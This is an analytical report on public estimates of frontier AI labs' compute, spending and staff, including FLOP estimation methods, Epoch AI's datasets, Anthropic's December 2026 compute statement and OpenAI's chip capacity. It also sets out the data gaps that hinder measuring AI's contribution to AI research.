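# Public data on the compute, spending and staff of frontier AI labs, and what it lacks for measuring AI's contribution to AI research

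## What a study of AI's contribution to AI progress has to measure

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Building a new model requires chips, data and skilled staff. Since about 2025, the labs' existing models have also done a good deal of the work, writing code and helping to run experiments. Researchers want to know how much of recent progress comes from that help. If the share is large and growing, each generation of models speeds up development of the next, and progress could accelerate without more chips or people. An attribution study tries to estimate this share by dividing growth in AI capability among its causes. It needs a figure for each cause, but the labs publish few of these figures.

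A change in the pace of progress in 2024 shows the difficulty. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the AI industry, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines models' scores on dozens of benchmarks (standard tests) by jointly estimating how capable each model is and how hard each test is. Its scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

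The best score rose by 8.3 points a year up to early April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025. The estimate rests on only 17 record-setting models, and its 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, reports a similar break, but its detection test also raised a false alarm 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data with no acceleration.

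Later work strengthens the evidence for acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight growth curves on four measures of capability, judging each curve by how well it predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed acceleration, and all three are weighted toward mathematics and programming. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the slopes at 6 and 14 points a year. The top score that month, 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, is almost exactly on the steeper line.

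Within the same few months, labs put more effort into reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct results) and let models compute for longer on each answer. Their inputs were also growing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. AI assistance probably didn't cause the 2024 break, because even in February 2025 estimates of its effect on engineers' productivity were not clearly above zero. Whether it has contributed to progress since then is an open question.

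### From capability to research output

A model can improve because its developer trained it with more compute or used better methods. Researchers measure the quality of the methods as algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples, reaching a given level of capability takes a third of the training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the product of efficiency and training compute "effective compute".

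To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the training recipe stays the same and only the scale differs, so the rise in capability with scale shows the effect of compute alone. They attributed the rest of the rise in frontier capability to better methods. Their central estimate is that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, but estimates from the different families ranged from 1 to 50 times. On the paper's scale, frontier capability rose 0.55 units a year. Better methods contributed about 0.3 units of that, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, or from under a fifth to about nine tenths of all progress.

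*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same subtraction to study how much time workers save with successive models. It credits 56% of the gain to training compute and 44% to everything else, which includes users learning to work with the models. A more basic problem is that compute and methods grew together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that gains credited to software may have been possible only because compute was rising.

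AI's help with research enters after this split. It is one possible reason why methods improved, alongside more researchers and more experiments.

### The accounting equation

Growth in research output equals the weighted growth of experimental compute and effective labor, plus the contribution of internal model use, plus a residual:

g_Y = w_E g_E + w_L g_L + m + u

- g_Y is growth in research output, here the gain in algorithmic efficiency.
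- g_E is growth in experimental compute: what a lab spends on making models apart from the final training runs of released ones. It covers experiments, synthetic data, and failed or unreleased runs.
- g_L is growth in effective labor, meaning research headcount adjusted for skill, hours and role.
- w_E and w_L are weights. Each gives the percentage rise in research output from 1% more of that input.
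- m is the contribution of internal model use, a lab's staff running AI models to help with their own research and engineering.
- u is the residual, the growth left over after every measured cause.

The growth rates are natural logarithms of growth factors, so that contributions add up instead of multiplying.

Nobody observes the weights directly, so Cunningham and colleagues infer them from budgets. A lab that wants the most research for its money will shift spending until the last dollar on chips yields as much research as the last dollar on salaries. An input's weight then equals its share of research spending. If managers misjudge, the shares still reflect what they believed each input was worth. The equation also assumes that tripling all research inputs triples efficiency. The paper allows for other rates of return but uses roughly this one, since efficiency and inputs have both grown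 about threefold a year. An analyst cannot estimate that rate from the years under study, because the residual would then be zero by construction.

The natural measure of m is inference compute (compute that runs finished models) used for research, weighted by its share of spending. The measure also has to account for improvements in the models. Older estimates that the paper cites imply that one extra point on the capability index is equivalent to 16% to 35% more inference compute.

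Without a measurement of m, subtraction can't separate it from u. Economists have had this problem since the 1950s, when Robert Solow subtracted the growth of capital and labor from the growth of output and attributed the remainder to technical change. In AI research, the remainder includes any help from AI along with ideas from rival labs and published papers, better data, luck, and every error in the measured inputs. A large remainder is therefore weak evidence that AI helped, and a small one doesn't rule it out, because an overestimate of compute growth can offset a real contribution. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, adds that this kind of evidence comes late, because capabilities can be observed only once a model exists.

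### A worked example

A hypothetical lab triples its experimental compute in a year, while its effective labor grows by a factor of 1.5. Its research output, measured as algorithmic efficiency, also triples. An analyst who has no figures for the lab's internal model use assigns weights of 0.6 to compute and 0.4 to labor.

Output grew by ln 3 = 1.10. Compute contributed 0.6 × ln 3 = 0.66 of that and labor 0.4 × ln 1.5 = 0.16, together 0.82. The residual is 0.28, a quarter of all growth, and it includes whatever AI contributed. The table changes one of these figures at a time.

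| Case | Weighted input growth | Residual | Residual as share of output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.82 | 0.28 | 25% |
| Compute grew 4 times, not 3 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Compute grew 2.5 times, not 3 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 35% |
| Effective labor grew 2 times, not 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 15% |
| Weights are 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labor | 0.68 | 0.42 | 38% |
| Research output grew 6 times, not 3 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 54% |

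The lab's use of AI is the same in every row. The result varies most with the figure for research output, and published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 3 to 10 times a year. Errors that vary at random from lab to lab also tend to shrink the apparent effect of an input in statistical estimates.

### Kinds of compute and how to count them

Only some of a lab's compute belongs in g_E. Development compute consists of experimental compute and the final training runs that produce the models a lab releases. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. Serving compute runs finished models for customers. Internal model use is hard to classify because it is an input to research but can use the same models and the same kind of chips as serving. For this reason, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates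 training, experiments and the running of AI researchers, and leaves the division of compute among them to future work.

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have fractional parts. The largest training runs take more than 10^25 FLOP. Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, converting other chips to Nvidia H100s by their rated speed on 8-bit numbers. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Real workloads run well below the rated speed. At 30% of it, ten thousand H100s take about 20 days to perform 10^25 FLOP.

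Rated speed also misses some improvements. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that worldwide 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times in a year while capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. If labs' own chips followed the same pattern, a study that counted H100-equivalents would understate the growth of internal model use by about that difference.

H100-equivalents describe the stock of computing capacity on a given date, whereas research uses the computation done over a period. If a lab has 100,000 chips throughout one year and adds more at a steady pace to reach 200,000 by the end of the next, its stock doubles but its annual computation grows only 1.5 times. Year-end headcounts have the same problem. Sales of new chips add to the stock and can grow at a different rate from it. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with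 an estimated 3.3 times a year for the total stock.

Spending figures also have to be adjusted for changes in price. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth at 4 times a year, compared with 3 times at OpenAI. If spending triples while the price of computation falls by a quarter, the amount of computation bought has grown fourfold. Salary figures can instead overstate growth, since a bidding war raises the wage bill without adding any research. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index fits AI research, where the price of compute falls quickly but wages do not.

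A study also has to work out how much of a reported total belongs to each lab. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose chips also serve search, advertising and cloud customers, so Alphabet's totals overstate what the lab has. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, so those chips appear in other companies' accounts. Industry totals are no substitute for lab figures, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Measuring labor raises a similar problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* observes that a narrow definition of the field leaves out people in adjacent fields who also drive progress, while a broad one includes too many people.

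### The series an ideal study would have

Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, whose *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) announced a collection of figures on revenue, funding, staff and compute spending. Epoch AI has since added estimates of the chips that five leading labs use and a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Labs could easily supply some of the missing series. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they report compute's share of research spending, which would help determine the weights, and rates this as highly feasible because companies already track such costs for budgets and taxes.

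In the table, "good" means a regular series that a study can use with ordinary care, and "partial" means scattered estimates or a stand-in for the right quantity.

| Series | Use in the study | Public data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of each model | Research output | Good | Omits models that labs keep internal |
| Training compute of each model | Separates compute from better methods | Partial | Scarce for leading models since 2024 |
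| Compute capacity of each lab | Upper limit on all uses of compute | Partial | Outside estimates, for a few labs |
| Division of compute among final runs, experiments and serving | g_E | Partial | Estimates for single years, no continuous series |
| Research staff by role and seniority | g_L | Partial | Total headcount stands in for researchers |
| Pay of research staff | Quality adjustment in g_L; weights | Partial | Few figures that cover a whole research staff |
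| Research spending by input | Weights | Partial | Rough estimates of some shares |
| Price index for research inputs | Turns spending into quantities | Absent | No standard index fits |
| Inference compute used for research | m | Absent | Companies have given growth rates without levels |
| Effect of internal model use on research output | m | Partial | Mostly staff's own estimates of their productivity |

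## Estimating the compute used to train a single model

Training compute is the number of operations a developer's chips perform to produce one model. Leading labs rarely publish it, so attribution studies rely on outside estimates, many from Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models.

When a developer reports a model's total training compute, Epoch AI records that figure. For other models, the *Estimation* section of its database documentation describes two main approaches: counting the operations used in training, or multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the second approach usually requires guessing how efficiently the chips ran. If a lab has disclosed almost nothing, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores or the cost of training.

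### Counting operations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add the result to a running sum. This forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter. During training, a backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. Each training token therefore costs about 6 operations per parameter:

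training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer goes through the same data twice, its tokens count twice.

The rule applies to dense models, in which every parameter acts on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many blocks, called experts, so the parameter count should include only the parameters active on each token. For a model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion on each token, counting all of them would make the compute estimate ten times too high.

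The rule also overestimates the training compute of some small models. Almost a third of the parameters in the original transformer, a translation model from 2017, are in lookup tables that need no arithmetic. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count is 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP, while the rule gives about 9.5 × 10^18. Such tables make up a tiny share of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Multiplying chips by time

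The other approach starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × rated speed × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of its chips' rated speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so large runs typically reach 30% to 50%.

A chip's rated speed depends on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an analyst who guesses the wrong format can be off by a factor of two. Errors can be larger for older hardware. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports one chip running for one week but not the format, which leaves a fourfold uncertainty. The database counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although an 8-bit operation takes less chip time.

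For GPT-4, even the hardware figures are second-hand. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, indicating that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's rated 16-bit speed of 3.1 × 10^14 FLOP per second, that many chips would perform 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to a utilization of about a third.

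When the length of a training run is unknown, analysts estimate it from typical runs. Across 38 frontier language models with an estimated duration, Epoch AI found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. An analyst who assumed three months for every year would miss the growth in compute that comes from longer runs.

### Both methods on one model

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from 2024, to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

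6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is also the figure in Epoch AI's database.

Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours of training, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. An H100 is rated at 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second for the 16-bit numbers Meta used, so the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations at full speed. Meta reported 38% to 43% utilization, so the second method gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about 10% to 25% more than the first.

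The six-times rule probably explains part of the gap, because it omits some operations in the model's attention layers, and these operations increase with the length of the text. Some of the chip-hours may also have been lost to interruptions or used for work after pretraining. An outsider who knew the chip-hours but had to assume a utilization of 30% to 50% would get 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 operations. The two methods therefore agree closely enough for most purposes when a model is well documented, and the large errors come from undisclosed inputs.

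### Inferring compute from scores and prices

Epoch AI estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches that model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about a third too low, and more than four times the true figure for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open model.

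The method also overestimates the compute used to train newer models, because training methods keep improving and the curve is fitted to older models. If efficiency triples every year, a curve that is two years out of date gives an estimate nine times too high. Epoch AI tried to limit this error by fitting only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way because the result would probably have been too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on how long they compute before answering.

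Compute estimates inferred from a model's capability also make an attribution study circular if it compares capability with compute. Epoch AI advises users to filter such estimates out.

Another way to estimate compute is from the cost of training. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. For example, at an assumed $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, $30 million buys 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit speed. The estimate depends on the rental price and on what the developer included in the cost. DeepSeek's widely quoted cost figure left out earlier experiments.

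The size of a lab's chip fleet puts a rough upper limit on the compute used in a single training run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs (the type of chip used for AI) at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. It was implausible that OpenAI would use so much of its fleet on one run for months, which fits Epoch AI's view that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. But the limit doesn't show how much compute a lab actually used. xAI had a data center big enough for a 10^27 FLOP run, and outside estimates of its largest run ranged from about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP.

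### How reliable the database is

Epoch AI grades each database entry by its uncertainty. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the grades have stood for 90% confidence intervals:

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | Developer reported the figure, or only utilization is assumed |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Another important input, such as number format, is ambiguous |
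| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Hardware and training time are themselves estimates |

The grade reflects whichever is least certain of parameters, dataset size and compute, so the compute figure can be more certain than its grade. Still, with a "speculative" estimate of 10^26 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. Growth rates are less certain than single estimates because they combine the errors in two of them. If the errors in two "confident" estimates are independent, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of almost 5 either way.

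The best public tally of the largest models is Epoch AI's list of 33 models, released or announced up to mid-2025, that Epoch believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The list uses its own labels, which don't exactly match the database grades.

| Developer | High precision | Low precision | Speculative, with a figure | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
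| Google | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| All others | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Epoch AI marks only one figure on the list, the total for Inflection-2 from the start-up Inflection, as directly reported by the developer. Most of the other high-precision figures are operation counts based on known numbers of parameters and tokens, mainly for models from Meta, Nvidia and Chinese developers. None of the 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has a high-precision estimate, and eight have no figure. Those are the labs whose progress an attribution study most needs to explain. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought used less than 10^25 FLOP, though it could not confidently rule out that they used more.

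### Compute that the estimates miss

The formulas work best for a model that a developer pretrains once, from scratch, on text that already exists. Labs have moved away from that pattern in several ways.

Reinforcement learning is the largest change. Epoch AI's totals are meant to include it, since they are an unweighted sum of pretraining and the stages after it, called post-training. But an estimate based only on a model's size and pretraining data leaves it out. During reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at each problem. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more. Labs seldom disclose how many attempts they generate or how long the attempts are.

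In 2025 Epoch AI guessed that the reasoning training for o1 took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o, its probable base. It also reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at 10% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase would make the two roughly equal, and an estimate that counted only pretraining would miss about half the total. That pace could not last, and Epoch AI expected it to end within about a year. Reasoning training's current share at the leading labs is unknown.

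In its totals, Epoch AI deliberately excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that other models produce for training. Generating this data took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which is an extreme case. Labs also use models to filter data, to build practice environments and to score attempts during reinforcement learning. An attribution study should count the compute used to generate synthetic data as experimental compute, but no public series does.

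Distillation raises a similar problem. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", as Meta did with the smaller Llama 4 models. Suppose the student has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher with a trillion active parameters processes all of those tokens, its forward passes alone take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as much. Training the teacher takes even more compute, and an analyst has to decide how to divide that compute among the teacher's students.

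Several released models can also share one pretrained base. Anthropic's published loss figures, which measure how well a model predicts text after pretraining, are identical for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, so the three models probably had the same base. Yet Epoch AI's list has separate estimates for 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25 FLOP) and 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10^25). Either figure may be a fair total for its model, but adding them to estimate Anthropic's total training compute would count the base twice. The two estimates are also nearly equal, although scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 for 3.5 Sonnet to 140.5 for 3.7 Sonnet. Some of that gain must have come from later training that neither estimate separates out.

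Labs may also continue pretraining an existing base model instead of starting from scratch. The new model's total then includes compute used for the old one, so it overstates the compute added that year.

### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare check on these estimates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates have typically been too high and that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of the models below that threshold set new capability records, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of the models took considerably less.

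According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. A figure for pretraining alone would have been much less informative.

Epoch AI's published list allows only an indirect comparison, because its newest Claude models date from 2025. It gives speculative estimates of 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI considered anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible for Opus 4. Anthropic's statement doesn't contradict these figures, but it undermines extrapolating from them along the industry trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a successor released a year after Opus 4, which came out in May 2025, would have used 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, at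 least seven times as much as any model under Anthropic's limit. Epoch AI had also projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and few of them can be Claude models.

A closer comparison comes from Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong and had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series. Nesov worked partly from Anthropic's prices and profit margins, which give a rough idea of how large a model the company can afford to serve. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov concluded that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26, which would make the old guess at least three times too high, and revised the inputs:

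| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Compute by the six-times rule | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |

No single assumption was wildly off. The number of parameters enters the calculation twice because the number of tokens scales with it, so cutting it by 30% halves the compute. Halving the tokens per parameter halves the compute again. The chip estimate fell only by half because the revised version assumes the slower number format. Anthropic's statement doesn't confirm the new inputs, and other combinations would also fit under the limit.

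The statement gives only an upper bound, probably chosen because 10^26 is a legal threshold in California and New York, and no value for any model. It covers "most" models but doesn't name them. Nesov reads it as consistent with higher totals for Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5 too. Those are among the most capable models Anthropic released in 2026, so the exceptions could include the models that matter most for measuring progress at the frontier. Many of the models below the threshold may be small ones such as Haiku 5.5, but the statement also refers to record-setting models, so not all of them were small.

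The statement excludes models from before 2026 and three models that Anthropic had not released by December. According to 机器之心, one of those three is the strongest model in use inside the company, which makes it the most likely to be helping with research. Anthropic also hasn't made clear whether its totals include synthetic data or the training of a teacher model. If some Opus models learned from Mythos, as Nesov suggests Opus 4.8 may have, their own runs could be small because much of the learning had already happened in Mythos's larger run.

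The upper bound is still useful for an attribution study because it makes it less likely that larger training runs drove most of the improvement in the models it covers. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, and thought it possible for a developer to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. But Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. A lab's total compute use can therefore grow quickly while the figure for each model barely changes.

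## Estimating how much compute each lab has

No frontier lab publishes a count of its chips. The best public substitute is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), which estimates the computing power available to five labs for research, training and serving customers. It builds on three other Epoch datasets. AI Chip Sales counts the chips that manufacturers have sold, AI Chip Owners divides them among companies, and AI Data Centers covers individual sites.

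The method for estimating compute differs by lab. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs use their parent companies' chips, so an estimate has to trace the chips from sale to owner to user. Estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their compute, start from electrical power. For SpaceXAI (xAI's name since SpaceX acquired it), the main evidence is the size of two data centers near Memphis.

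### From chips sold to chips in use

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, reports its revenue from computing products every quarter but not how many chips it sells. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for AI Chip Sales splits that revenue among chip models, using executives' remarks to investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price. Nvidia's computing revenue came to $111 billion from February to October 2025. Epoch estimates that year's prices at $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or the similar H200, and $33,000 to $49,000 for the main chips of the newer Blackwell generation.

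Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells through October, not counting China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its Blackwell count is about 15% below his figure. Its Hopper count is closer partly because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions in light of Huang's figure.

Estimates for other chips have been revised more. Google buys its own chips, called TPUs, through the chip designer Broadcom, and the model estimates how many by dividing Google's estimated payments by an estimated price per chip. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about when Google had switched to newer TPUs. This raised the estimated computing power of all TPUs by 36%, although the estimated number of chips rose only 5%. Two months later Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2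 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed volumes. Because of these revisions, it is worth recording the date on which the data was downloaded.

The next step is to work out who bought the chips. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated each company's share. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for AI Chip Owners checks these shares against capital expenditure. For example, if Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of its fast-growing investment in 2025, which seems unlikely, so the dataset uses about 13%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, and that five American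 companies owned over 70%. Soon after that release, Epoch AI found that it had double-counted about 1 million H100-equivalents owned by Oracle, or 5% of the total.

Chips that a manufacturer has sold may not be running yet. Nvidia records revenue on delivery, often to a server maker, and the servers still need assembly and installation. The cloud company CoreWeave put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of that year. Because sales grow so fast, even a short delay makes a large difference to the number of chips running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Of those, 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two.

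Data centers provide a way to estimate compute that depends less on sales figures. Satellite images show the cooling units outside a building. The number and size of their fans indicate how much heat they can remove, and so how much power the equipment inside can draw. At one building of Google's Omaha data center, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit document. Analysts can also check estimates against permits for backup generators and statements by builders. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for AI Data Centers reports that its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. When Epoch's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a single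 building, far too much for its size.

The data center series covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It also can't reliably assign capacity to labs, because rental deals for a given site are often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the whole Omaha site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and lists Google DeepMind as the user, but labels that entry speculative. SemiAnalysis sells a similar satellite-based model to companies but doesn't publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

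### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

Of the five labs, only OpenAI has published its capacity in units of power for several years. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Friar uses the figures to argue that revenue follows compute, but doesn't define what kind of power they measure.

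Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the last of these figures into a number of chips. Its model repeatedly samples each uncertain input from a range of values to produce a median and a 90% interval.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 1,900 MW | Fixed |
| Add or subtract for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Multiply for the meaning of "power" | 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
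| Multiply for errors in OpenAI's own figure | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| Power of the computing equipment | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Delay between Nvidia's sale and use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| Equipment power per unit of server power | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |

The largest source of uncertainty in the power figure is whether OpenAI counted only the power used by computing equipment (IT power) or that of the whole facility, including cooling. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The model assigns a 90% probability to IT power, partly because that usage is more common in the industry and partly because the facility reading would leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100-equivalents, which the analysts found surprisingly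 low.

The remaining steps convert power into a number of chips. An H100 needs about 1,275 watts including its share of the server, or 1,450 watts once the other computing equipment in the building is added. A Blackwell chip in a GB200 server needs about 2,090 watts with the same equipment included, but is rated at 2.53 times the speed of an H100. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s and about 1,210 if they are GB200s. At 1,950 MW, OpenAI would have 1.3 million H100-equivalents if it used only H100s and 2.4 million if it used only GB200s.

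OpenAI hasn't disclosed its mix of chips, so the model assumes that the chips it added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales outside China, after allowing for the delay. For example, if Nvidia sold only H100s and older A100s in some period, and the H100s accounted for 60% of the total power, then 60 of every 100 MW that OpenAI added after the delay would go to H100s. Assuming a longer delay means that the chips added in 2025 are older and the estimate of total compute is lower. The assumption about the mix is reasonable for a company that rented mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, but a customer with priority access to Blackwells would have had more compute than the model estimates.

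It will fit 2026 less well, because each new type of chip needs its own conversion from power to speed. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports an agreement for 457 MW of chips from Nvidia's rival AMD, equal to about a quarter of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI has also developed its own chip, Jalapeño, and *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) announced the chip's first measured results in August.

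### Checking power against spending

Researchers can also estimate a lab's compute from its cloud spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these annual totals to estimate OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the hourly rental price of an H100-equivalent.

| Method | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
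|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 4.5 times |
| Spending | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) | 3.2 times |

For the end of 2025, the median estimates from the power and spending methods differ by only 6%. That is good evidence for the level of compute, though the methods may not be fully independent if OpenAI's spending was one reason the facility-power reading was judged too low. For the end of 2024, the spending estimate is about a third higher than the power estimate. The intervals overlap, but the two methods imply different growth rates, and an attribution study needs the growth rate. If experimental compute grew in step with the total and has a weight of 0.6, it contributes 0.91 to research output by the power method and 0.71 by the spending method.

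Epoch AI prefers the power estimates because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for both dates, whereas the spending model depends on guesses about chip prices and the timing of purchases within each year. But the disclosed figures are rounded. OpenAI's 0.2 GW for 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, and rounding alone means that capacity could have grown by a factor of anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3 in 2024. Improvements in chips would add to the growth in compute.

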